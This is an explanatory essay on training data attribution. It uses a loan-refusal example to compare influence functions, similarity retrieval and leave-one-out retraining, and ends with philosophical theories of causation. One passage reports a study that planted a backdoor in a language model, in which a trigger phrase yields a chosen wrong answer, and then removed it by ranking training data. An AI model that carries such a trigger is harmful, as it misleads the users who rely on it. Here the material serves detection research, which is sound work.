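# Explaining a Model's Decision by Its Training Examples

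## What it means to explain a decision by its training examples

Training data attribution is a family of methods that explain a machine-learning model's output by pointing to the data the model learned from. Most other explanations concern the case being decided, such as an applicant's income or a patient's scan. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. The applicant asks why, and a loan officer hands over ten old loan files with the names blacked out, saying that these ten caused the refusal. Several of the borrowers defaulted, but one or two of the files look nothing like the applicant's. Whether this is a satisfying explanation depends largely on what the officer means by "caused" and what the applicant wanted the explanation for.

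In the vocabulary of the field, each old file is a training example and the applicant's own case is the query.

### How training ties a model to its data

A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. The bank supplies past files, each of which pairs a description of a borrower (income, debts, years in the job) with an outcome, repaid or defaulted. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula's predictions fit those outcomes as well as possible. The measure of misfit is the loss: a number for each example, low when the prediction lies close to the recorded outcome and high when it lies far off. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write the training examples as z₁ to zₙ, the parameters as θ and the loss as L. Training then looks for

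θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Each example contributes one term to that sum, so it can affect the result. Removing a term usually moves the minimum.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, the predicted risk of default, which is the same for everybody. The bank has five past loans, of which three defaulted (recorded as 1) and two were repaid (recorded as 0). If the loss is the squared error, the best parameter is the average, 0.6. If the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.55, it will refuse the applicant. If it deletes one defaulted loan and retrains the model, the average of the remaining four is 0.5, so it approves the applicant. If it deletes a repaid loan instead, the predicted risk rises to 0.75.

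Real models train on far more than five files, and removing one seldom changes much, so researchers score the size of the change, not only whether the decision flips. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of a training example's score, called the leave-one-out effect, as the loss on the query after retraining without that example, minus the loss before.

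The definition fits the loan case awkwardly, because loss compares a prediction with the true outcome, and nobody ever learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. One way round is to track the model's confidence in its own prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reads its scores in this way: a positive score means that confidence should drop if the example goes, a negative score that it should rise. Training examples can thus oppose a decision as well as support it. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), opposition arises, for instance, when the model treats a training example as similar to the query but the example carries a different label. For the refused applicant, that would be a borrower with much the same finances who paid everything back. (Signs vary between papers. Zhu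 and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give helpful examples a negative score, since extra weight on them lowers the loss.)

To find these scores by brute force, the bank would have to retrain the model once for every file it holds. Nor can it read them directly from the finished model. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that training an ordinary language model spreads each example's influence over many parameters, so there is no single component to inspect for it. Practical methods therefore estimate each example's effect, most often with an influence function, a formula that predicts the result of retraining without doing it.

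### Four displays that look alike

Ten files on a screen could have come from several quite different procedures, and the applicant could not tell which by looking at them.

The simplest procedure is to retrieve similar examples, which *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of the field, describes as a search for the training examples closest to the query. The search can compare either the raw contents of the files or the numbers that a neural network computes on its way to an output, and the model affects which examples are chosen only in the second case. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, gives the example of a house for sale, whose similar examples are houses of similar size and age in the adjacent area, whatever the model predicts for them. A bank that explains a refusal with such files is claiming that they resemble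 the applicant's file, without claiming that the decision would have been different if they had been missing from the training data.

The display can still be useful as a justification. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) separates an explanation, which answers a "why" question, from a justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it came about. Ten similar borrowers who all defaulted would make a respectable justification for the refusal. Presenting them as an explanation would be misleading, and current terminology makes that easy to do. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has a feature named "training data attribution". It retrieves the training examples whose internal representations most resemble that of the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues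 (2026) state explicitly in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that they claim similarity and not training influence, but a user who sees only the feature's name would probably assume it shows influence.

Prototypes are typical cases, such as a standard default or a standard repayment. They represent a class or the whole dataset, and Poché and colleagues note that developers mostly select them without using the model. Prototypes selected this way describe the data, for example by showing what borrowers who default tend to look like.

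In one exception, the prototypes are working parts of the model. Ley and colleagues built a language model, PRISM, that compares its internal state at each word with a bank of learned prototypes and keeps the few that match best. It scores every candidate next word by adding up the contributions of these prototypes and a remainder that they do not capture, so one can read off exactly how much each prototype added. But a PRISM prototype is the centre of a cluster and may not match any single training example. The exact contributions are those of the prototype, and the training passages displayed beside it are only its neighbours. To score the passages themselves, Ley and colleagues use influence functions, which PRISM's design makes roughly 500 times faster to compute than comparable methods on ordinary models.

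Text matching applies to language models, such as one a bank might use to draft its refusal letters. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in a model's response that occur word for word in its training data. For the largest model it covers, that data comes to 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 3.2 billion documents. The tool keeps the longer and rarer passages and retrieves up to ten documents for each, in about four and a half seconds per response. When a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found web pages containing the same words.

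The claim that a string appears in the training data is modest and very secure, because anyone can check it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) warns against reading the matching documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence for it. Yet it also defends the method with the rule of thumb that overlapping documents are likely to be influential. That may well be right, but the paper's evaluation graded the documents for their relevance to the response, not their influence on it.

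The officer's word "caused" has backing only when the examples are ranked by estimated influence. Whoever presents such a list claims that the output would have differed by roughly the stated amount if the model had been trained without the example. Koh and Liang ask how a model's output would change in that case, and their experiments show that influential examples need not resemble the input. They trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each, and picked a fish that both classified correctly. One classifier compared images more or less pixel by pixel. Images less similar to the chosen fish had less influence on its output, and similar-looking fish mostly helped while dogs mostly hurt. The other classifier was a neural network with only its top layer retrained. Both dogs and fish could help or hurt its output, and some of the most helpful images for recognising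 the fish were dogs, including some so unlike the fish in the network's internal representation that a search for similar examples would never have returned them.

Koh and Liang give two reasons for the gap. Examples that the model fits badly have more influence, so an outlier can matter more than a close match. An example also has more influence when the rest of the data do little to limit the change its removal would cause. Both effects appear in another of their experiments, on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered 20,000 patients, with 127 features each. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted. This left four children, three of them readmitted, and the model then misjudged many children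 in the test data. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the fault, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the marker for being a child. Influence scores for one misjudged child did reveal it, because the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

The result is impressive, but the case was favourable because the experimenters had planted the fault and the four records were the only ones of children in the training data. A loan refusal that depends on thousands of ordinary files will seldom produce a list whose top few records rank so clearly above the rest.

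### The two usual alternatives

An applicant is more likely to receive one of two other kinds of explanation. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it affected the decision, and might show that the applicant's debts counted heavily and the postcode hardly at all. For language models, Madsen and colleagues define a token's attribution as the change in the output's score when a stand-in trained to represent absence replaces that token. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the result. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the debts had been 4,000 euros lower. Poché and colleagues credit Wachter and co-authors with introducing counterfactual explanations to explainable AI research.

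These methods are easy to confuse because they all involve "what if" questions. Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation vary the applicant's details while keeping the model fixed, whereas training data attribution keeps the applicant fixed and varies the training data, which also changes the model. Koh and Liang describe this as the difference between explaining a prediction in terms of the model and explaining where the model came from.

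Past files can also provide counterfactual explanations. A bank can show a refused applicant the most similar borrower in the training data whom the model would approve, as an example of what an approved application would have looked like. But the bank picks that file because it is close to the applicant's and on the other side of the decision boundary, without estimating how the file affected the model.

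The choice of method largely determines who can use the explanation. Mucsányi and colleagues favour tracing errors to training examples because developers can then correct a wrong label, drop a faulty record or add cases that the data lack. The refused applicant cannot change the repayment history of ten strangers, so an explanation that cites his debt, which he can pay down, is more useful to him.

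### Where the idea came from

Answering with past cases comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. *When Collective Knowledge Meets Crowd Knowledge in a Smart City* traces case-based reasoning to Roger Schank and his students, with early systems such as Janet Kolodner's CYRUS appearing in the early 1980s. A later account by Aamodt and Plaza, summarised by Poché and colleagues, divides the work into four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise it where it does not fit, and retain the result for next time. Such a program derives its answer from the retrieved case, so showing the user that case is guaranteed to show where the answer came from. Researchers later attached the retrieval step to neural networks that do not derive their answers this way, an arrangement known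 as a twin system. A twin system still shows the user a past case, but that case is not guaranteed to be the source of the answer.

Influence scores have a separate origin in statistics. Zhu and Cangelosi trace influence functions to Hampel's 1974 work, and Koh and Liang point to a line of papers by Cook and others from 1977 onwards. These statisticians wanted to help analysts see how much the models they had fitted depended on particular observations. They worked with small datasets, and one study from 1980 had 24 observations and ten variables.

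In 2017, Koh and Liang brought the technique to neural networks by finding an efficient way to approximate the calculation. They mentioned the people affected by automated decisions as one reason for wanting explanations, but their demonstrations served developers and security researchers: comparing classifiers, finding gaps in the data, catching wrong labels, and showing how an attacker could tamper with a training set. Much of the later work has tried to make the calculation faster. *Concept Influence* (2026) credits Grosse and colleagues with scaling influence functions up to large language models in 2023. Nguyen and colleagues complain that the field has paid little attention to what users need.

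### Four questions for the evidence

Mucsányi and colleagues list several properties of a good explanation, including soundness, simplicity, relevance to the user's goal and fit with what a person can grasp. They consider the other properties just as important as soundness, but observe that researchers test them far less often. For the ten loan files, these properties reduce to three questions, and the law adds a fourth.

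An influence list is faithful if it is true of the model. One can test this by removing the listed files, retraining the model and seeing how its behaviour changes, but the test is well defined only once its details are fixed. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) defines influence relative to the behaviour measured, the change made to the example and the retraining process assumed, so two lists can disagree without either being wrong.

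An accurate list of influential training examples may still mean nothing to the reader. The dog that helped a model identify a fish is a faithful explanation but a baffling one. A reader can also misunderstand an example without anyone noticing. Poché and colleagues describe a viewer who sees two red, round objects and assumes the colour matters, when the model relies on shape. They judge influential examples to be more relevant to the model than similar ones, but harder to interpret.

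Whether the list also helps someone act depends on what that person needs. A developer wants to repair the model. A loan officer has to decide whether to overrule it, and an explanation that only increases the officer's trust does harm whenever the model is wrong. Accepting a model's wrong decision is known as overreliance. The applicant wants to know what to change, or whether to contest the refusal.

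Even an accurate list of training examples may not meet a legal duty to explain a decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice stating its reasons. Whether ten other people's files count as reasons depends on the wording of the rules.

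## The calculation behind "these examples caused this"

A loan officer who says that ten old files caused a refusal is making a claim about a model that does not exist, namely the one the bank would have if it had trained without those files. The direct way to check the claim is to build that model. Take one training example z out of the data, train again in the same way, and compare the outputs. If θ̂ stands for the original parameters and θ̂₋z for the parameters after retraining without z, then

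leave-one-out effect of z = f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂)

where f is the number one has decided to track. Many papers track the loss on the query, but Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, allow any smooth function of the model. For a refused loan the handiest choice is the predicted risk of default. A file then supports the refusal if the risk falls when the bank removes it.

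Suppose the model estimates an applicant's risk as the share of defaults among the 12 comparable borrowers in its training data. Ten of them defaulted, so the estimate is 83.3%, and the bank refuses anyone above 50%. Removing one defaulter leaves nine defaults among 11 borrowers, which lowers the estimate to 81.8%. Each defaulter's record therefore has a leave-one-out effect of −1.5 percentage points. Removing one of the two borrowers who repaid raises the estimate to 90.9%, an effect of +7.6 points.

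No single file changes the refusal. The two files with the largest effects, both for people who repaid their loans, are the only two that count against it. An officer who sorted the files by the size of their effects and ignored the sign would list these two as the top "causes" of the refusal.

The bank can do this calculation by hand with 12 files, but for a large model it needs an influence function to estimate the result.

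### From retraining to a formula

Deletion is all or nothing, and one cannot differentiate a jump. Koh and Liang therefore start by changing the weight of z a little. Let ε be a small extra weight on its loss:

θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] + ε × L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the model the bank already has. Every example starts with a weight of 1/n, so setting ε to −1/n cancels z's term, which is equivalent to deleting z from the training data. As ε moves from 0 to −1/n, the model changes continuously and z counts for less and less.

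The next step is to find how fast the minimum moves at the start of that path. At the bottom of a valley the ground is level. In symbols, the gradient ∇, which lists the slope along each parameter, is zero there. With R for the average training loss, the new minimum must satisfy

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Call the shift from the old minimum to the new one Δ. Close to the old minimum, the slope of R grows in proportion to the distance from it, so the first term is roughly HΔ, where H is a matrix called the Hessian. The second term is roughly ε∇L(z, θ̂), since the slope of z's own loss has hardly changed over so short a distance. Solving for the shift gives

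Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures the loss's curvature. It has one row and one column per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the slope along one parameter changes as another parameter moves. A given push moves the minimum less when the loss curves sharply around it than when the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, is the matrix version of dividing by the curvature, and it converts the push from z into the distance the minimum moves. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of z.

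What remains is to turn a movement of the parameters into a change of the output. Set ε to −1/n and multiply by the gradient of f:

f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the influence function in the form most useful for explaining a decision. (The raised T marks a product of two lists, computed by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.) The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the pull of z on the parameters, the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, and ∇f gives the effect of that change on the output in question.

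The 12 borrowers are a convenient test because their model has only one parameter, the estimated risk. With squared error as the loss, the slope of a defaulter's loss at 0.833 is 2 × (0.833 − 1), or −0.333, and the curvature is 2. The output is the parameter itself, so ∇f is 1. If a defaulter is removed, the formula predicts a change of (1/12) × (−0.333 / 2) = −0.0139, a fall of 1.4 points, and the true fall is 1.5. If a borrower who repaid is removed, it predicts a rise of 6.9 points, and the true rise is 7.6.

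The small error arises because the formula assumes the minimum keeps moving at its initial speed all the way to deletion, but the minimum speeds up as the total weight of the data shrinks. With 12,000 borrowers instead of 12, the error would be too small to notice.

For a large model, inverting the Hessian takes the most computation. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the matrix by approximating the product H⁻¹∇f once for each query, using only products of the Hessian with a vector. They then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example. Zhu and Cangelosi review two common ways to approximate H⁻¹∇f. LiSSA builds up the answer through repeated small corrections, often thousands of them. EK-FAC approximates the curvature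 layer by layer with much smaller matrices. Two tools that are both advertised as using "influence functions" can therefore return somewhat different scores for the same file.

### What the derivation assumes

The steps above rely on four conditions. The loss must be smooth enough to differentiate twice. Training must have reached the minimum, since otherwise ∇R is not zero at θ̂ and does not drop out. There must be only one minimum, or "the model without z" could mean several different models. And the loss must curve upwards in every direction, because otherwise its matrix of second derivatives has no inverse. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients meets all these conditions.

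Deep networks meet few of these conditions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that a network with more parameters than training examples has many minima, and that its random starting values help determine which one it reaches. The formula describes how the current minimum shifts, which corresponds to resuming training from the finished model. A network retrained from scratch without z may reach a different minimum. Flat directions are also common, and they leave the classical formula undefined, according to *Steering by Influence* (2026).

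Engineers also tend to stop training early, to save computing time or to avoid overfitting. If they then resume training without z, the output changes partly because z was removed and partly because the model has trained longer.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reject what they consider a widespread misconception, that influence functions apply only to losses with a single valley. The formula works at any minimum from which the loss rises in every direction, and it predicts how that particular minimum shifts. The loss can therefore have many valleys, but the problem of minima where it stays flat in some directions remains.

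In practice, researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is computed as if the network's outputs changed linearly with its parameters. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature, so adding a small constant λ to every entry on its diagonal gives a matrix, G + λI, that always has an inverse.

The patches also change what the formula estimates. Adding λ is equivalent to penalising movement away from the current parameters. Bae and colleagues found that the patched formula approximates what they named the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes the model one would get by undoing the fit to z while keeping the parameters, and the predictions on the other data, close to their current values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same interpretation for language models.

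Bae and colleagues then split the gap between the patched estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. The different starting point, the penalty on movement and the unfinished training accounted for most of it. The other two parts, straight-line extrapolation and inexact solution of the equations, are errors in the ordinary sense, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller. They conclude that the scores accurately measure a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind.

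How reassuring this is depends on the user. A developer hunting for mislabelled files may be satisfied with the new question, and Bae and colleagues argue that it may be the better one when training is unfinished, because the effect of extra training is only a nuisance. The loan officer is worse off, because "these files caused the refusal" sounds like a statement about the model the bank would have had without them, while the patched score describes a small local correction to the current model.

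### A behaviour, an intervention and a training process

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) names the separation of the target from the approximation used to estimate it as a major lesson of recent work. Li and colleagues turn that lesson into a definition in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* On their account, the influence of an example has no value until one has chosen

- a behaviour: the number one reads off the model for the query, such as its loss or its score for one answer;
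- an intervention: what happens to the training example, such as removal or extra weight;
- a training process: how the altered data lead to an altered model, such as a single update or complete retraining.

Influence is then the change in the behaviour, averaged over any randomness in training. If two methods make the same three choices and still disagree, at least one of them is inaccurate.

Li and colleagues classify the main families of methods as follows.

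| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal features | Model's output for the query | Add an artificial training term | One update |
| Similarity of gradients | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | One update |
| Trajectory-based methods | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | Effects added up over the course of training |
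| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Give the example infinitesimally more weight | Re-optimisation near the present minimum |
| Leave-one-out | Any chosen behaviour | Remove the example | Retraining |

The top row is surprising because a similar-example explanation isn't meant to measure influence. Li and colleagues show that a similarity score still equals the exact influence an example would have if one froze the network's internal features and took one training step on an artificial term that ignores the example's label. The mathematics is sound, but it gives little reason to treat similar files as causes of a refusal, because in that hypothetical update a borrower who defaulted and one who repaid would have the same effect if their finances were the same.

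Li and colleagues tested how much the choices matter using a model simple enough for exact calculation. They fitted a logistic regression to 20,000 small images of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. Its loss has a single minimum, which avoids the problems that arise with deep networks. They ranked 1,000 candidate training images for each of 1,000 queries, changed one choice at a time, and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They repeated the experiment with three random samples of the data.

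| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Overlap in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: loss against margin over the strongest rival class | 0.75 | 93% |
| Behaviour: loss against raw score for the class | 0.41 | 79% |
| Intervention: removal against very small extra weight | 0.98 | 94% |
| Intervention: removal against large extra weight | 0.77 | 59% |
| Training process: one update against five updates | 0.96 | 91% |
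| Training process: one update against re-optimisation | 0.04 | 38% |

For someone who will see only ten examples, the right-hand column matters more than τ, because they will never see the lower entries. By that standard, some of the choices are fairly harmless. Tracking the raw score instead of the loss changes the overall ranking considerably but keeps about four-fifths of the top entries. Choosing between a single update and re-optimisation matters much more. Those two rankings share barely a third of their top entries, and they agree on whether an image raises or lowers the loss only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This last comparison calls for caution because Li and colleagues represented re-optimisation by the inverse-Hessian formula with some damping, and did not carry it out in full.

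They repeated the exercise on a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. The choices of behaviour and training process mattered in much the same way, but the scores from removing an example and from giving it extra weight no longer agreed at all, with τ at −0.05 and 0.06 for the two weights they report. The two scores had opposite signs for around nine in ten candidates. Unfinished training may be the reason, since further optimisation would shift the output in the same direction whichever example they had altered.

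The choice of behaviour is harder when the output is a paragraph rather than a single number. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions, each with a written explanation and an answer. They had given 500 of the questions a wrong answer. Another 500 kept the right answer but had an explanation taken from a different question. For example, a question asking for the odd word out was paired with a statement that water is wet. The researchers tested whether an attribution method would rank the corrupted items at the top. On their measure, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.1.

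When the methods tracked the model's score for the answer, or its lead over the next-best answer, they found the wrong-answer items well, with results between 0.64 and 0.94. When they tracked the loss on the explanation, they did little better than chance, at 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for the mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity reached 0.60 by tracking the explanation and only 0.24 by tracking the answer's lead. So even a single response has one list of training examples behind the answer and another behind the reasoning above it, and a user who asks where "the response" came from could mean either.

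Choosing the right behaviour to measure can produce a very good list of training examples. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor: a certain phrase in a certain context made the model give a chosen wrong answer 81% of the time. They ranked the training data with a trajectory-based method that tracked the score for the answer, removed the top tenth and retrained. The backdoor then worked about 5% of the time, as rarely as when they removed the poisoned examples directly. Three other methods left the backdoor almost unchanged, so choosing the right behaviour was not enough without a suitable method.

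Lending makes the choice of training process harder. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* deals with systems whose outputs affect the data they learn from later. A bank's lending model is one such system, because the bank observes repayment only on the loans it grants. Without one file from 2019, the model might have approved different people in 2020, and some of its later training files would never have existed. Leave-one-out retraining removes the 2019 file but keeps all the later ones. Whether that is the right comparison is a matter of judgement, and a different comparison would give different scores.

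### Single scores and group effects

Each intervention in the table concerns one example, while the officer's claim concerns ten. For the 12 borrowers, one can calculate the group effect directly by removing defaulters one after another, then compare it with the sum of their individual effects.

| Defaulters removed | Estimate after retraining | Estimate predicted by adding up single effects |
|---|---|---|
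| 0 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| 7 | 60.0% | 72.7% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 71.2% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 68.2% |

Removing eight defaulters leaves four borrowers, two of whom defaulted. The estimate is then 50%, which is no longer above the threshold, so the bank approves the loan. The sum of the single effects predicts 71.2%, a clear refusal. It predicts a refusal even when all ten defaulters are removed and the only two borrowers left both repaid.

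Adding up the leave-one-out effects gives the wrong total because each deletion increases the influence of the remaining files. The first deletion lowers the estimate by 1.5 points and the eighth lowers it by ten, but a leave-one-out effect only measures the change from deleting one file while all the others remain.

The statement "these ten files caused the refusal" is true of the ten defaulters as a group, since the model would have approved the loan without them, but false of any one of them, since the refusal would have stood without that file. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. The officer also has no principled way to shorten the list. Removing eight files is enough to reverse the decision, but there are 45 ways to choose eight defaulters out of ten, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of them.

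An influence function does worse than exact leave-one-out effects here. Applying its estimate of 1.4 points eight times gives 72.2%. Its group score is always the sum of the individual scores, and Heo and colleagues emphasise that this additivity comes from the straight-line approximation, not from retraining. The function approximates both how the parameters move and how the output responds. In the loan example, all of the error comes from approximating how the parameters move. The correction Heo and colleagues propose applies to how the output responds, so it would not change the 72.2% figure.

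Examples in real training data can also be redundant. If a bank has two nearly identical files, adding both to the training data does about as much as adding one, so the sum of their scores counts the same evidence twice. Heo and colleagues find that in logistic regression, similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other because together they help locate the boundary between the classes. When one removes a group of similar examples, the sum tends instead to understate the effect, as it does with the defaulters. This matters for a list of ten because the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another.

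Searching directly for the most influential group of examples is generally intractable, as Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) note in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. To find the most influential eight files out of 10,000, a bank would have to compare more than 10²⁷ groups. Most tools therefore score each example once and take those with the highest scores, which would find the best group only if the examples did not interact.

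Tailor and colleagues offer a way round this, using a different idea of influence. They score a group by the information lost without it, meaning how much more uncertain the model becomes about the query. A second file that repeats the first adds little information, so their method favours varied examples. But in their formulas the uncertainty does not depend directly on the recorded outcomes, so two borrowers with the same finances would get the same score even if one had defaulted and the other had repaid. The applicant might learn from such a list which cases made the model confident, but not why the decision went against them.

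### Training as a draw from a distribution

Two training runs of a neural network on identical data usually produce different models, because each run starts from random parameters and takes in the examples in random order, in small batches. The explanation so far has left out this randomness, which does not affect an average of 12 numbers. If the bank removes one file, retrains, and finds that the applicant's risk has fallen by two points, the fall may have nothing to do with the file.

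*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) therefore recommends treating every score as a distribution and checking its variance before trusting it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues go further and redefine the quantity being estimated. They treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing an example changes that distribution, and the example's distributional influence is the difference in outputs between models trained with it and models trained without it.

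Different ways of measuring the difference between two distributions pick out different examples. One can compare the averages, compare the spreads, or use the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one would have to move the outcomes in one distribution to reproduce the other. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal moved the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour had a modest effect on the average but made the retrained models' predictions differ sharply from one another. A loan file like that neighbour would be an odd entry on the officer's list, because it makes the decision more predictable without doing much to make it a refusal.

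They also retrained networks on two standard datasets, one of concrete strength and one of handwritten digits, to see how similarly the measures rank random subsets of the training data. The top tenth of subsets by influence on the average shared about half its members (47% and 54%) with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance, but only 8% and 11% with the top tenth by change in spread, about what chance would produce. So one has to choose the measure, as well as the behaviour and the intervention, before a ranking means anything.

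The distributional view also offers a more favorable explanation of why influence estimates so often fail to match leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out effects are real but tiny compared with the variation between runs. In their experiment on the concrete data, predicted and actual outputs after removing single examples were almost uncorrelated in individual runs, but the correlation approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of runs. This supports the theory, but it also means that retraining once is a poor way to verify a list of influential examples.

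Their estimates in that experiment came from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through training step by step. Each time the example appears in a batch, it changes the parameters, and every later update modifies the accumulated effect of those changes, depending on the curvature of the loss at that point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if training settles into a minimum, and some further conditions hold, the accumulated effect converges to the influence function plus a component along the flat directions. The proof does not require a single minimum. In deep learning, it therefore justifies the formula better than the original derivation did, as a way of turning a sample of models trained with z into an approximate sample of models trained without it. But the conditions are not trivial, since training must run long enough with shrinking steps and the example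 must not move the parameters along the flat directions.

A refused applicant might object that one particular model turned them down, not a distribution of models. *MAGIC* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that standard attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how a particular trained model would have differed with other data. It instead holds the random choices fixed, with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples, so that only the data can make a difference. Repeating the calculation with other random choices can still recover the average.

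Holding the randomness fixed better matches the applicant's question, which is about one decision. But it takes the random choices in that training run as given. If the applicant's risk is close to the threshold, the bank might have approved the loan after retraining on the same files with different random choices. In that case, no list of files can explain the difference between refusal and approval.

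## What a cause must do to count as an explanation

Suppose the bank's calculation is correct, and the ten old loan files did push the model towards refusing. The applicant may still feel that nobody has explained the refusal. Almost every event has more causes than people want to know about, so correctly naming a few of them is not always enough to explain it.

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the driver's upbringing, the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Mentioning any of these explains the crash to some degree. Lewis adds that an explanation may still be unsatisfactory. It may be true but contain very little information, concern a part of the history that does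 not interest the listener, or be disorganised. On this view, the officer's list explains the refusal, well or badly, provided that the files are among the refusal's causes. If the model would still have refused had any single file been left out, it is doubtful whether they are.

### Whether a dispensable file is a cause

Lewis's theory of causation starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out a version in which one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lawyers call this the but-for test. In the example of the 12 borrowers, each of the ten defaulters' files fails this test, because the bank would still have refused the loan without that file.

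Lewis counts an event that fails the test as a cause if it starts a chain in which each event depends on the one before. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires, and the second, seeing this, holds back. The death does not depend on the first assassin, since the second would otherwise have fired. But the bullet in flight depends on the first assassin, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second has given up. The loan files do not start such a chain, because although the estimated risk of 83.3% depends on each file, the refusal does not depend on the estimate being 83.3% rather than 81.8%.

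Allowing for chance does not help either. When a process is partly random, Lewis requires that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Random choices in training can make a refusal partly a matter of chance, but removing one of many similar files would hardly change the odds of a refusal.

Lewis thought cases of overdetermination, such as this refusal, were poor tests for a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. He also thought they were fairly rare. That may be true of assassinations, but a bank's training data may contain thousands of borrowers with similar finances and the same outcome, so a theory that sets overdetermination aside leaves out most of the decisions a bank has to explain.

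Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, handle these cases by describing a situation with variables and the equations that connect them, then testing for dependence after changing some of the other variables. In one example, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. If the second arsonist had not dropped his match, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first match is a cause, and by the same argument so is the second. To keep the test from being too permissive, they also require that the imagined changes not prevent the outcome while the suspected cause is in place.

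Chockler and Halpern define degrees of causation in *Responsibility and Blame*. A cause has a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. In an election won 6–5, every winning vote has a responsibility of 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6.

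Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later tightened the test so that one may hold other variables only at their actual values. This removes some odd results. Under the earlier rules, if a candidate wins 17–2, adding a third candidate for whom nobody votes makes the two opposing voters causes of the victory. The drawback is that when lightning and a dropped match would each have burned the forest down, neither is a cause on its own, only part of a joint cause.

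Under another approach, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes among later refinements, something is a cause if it is a necessary member of a set that is sufficient for the outcome. The accounts give the following results for the ten defaulters and the two borrowers who repaid, if a loan is refused when the predicted risk is above 50%.

| Account | One defaulter's file | Groups of defaulters' files |
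|---|---|---|
| Causal dependence | Not a cause | The refusal depends on all ten taken together, and on any eight |
| Changing other variables | A cause, with responsibility 1/8 | Not needed, since each file is already a cause |
| Only holding variables fixed | Part of a cause | Any eight are a cause; all ten are not, since two are superfluous |
| Sufficient sets | A cause | Any three are enough for refusal, alongside the two who repaid |

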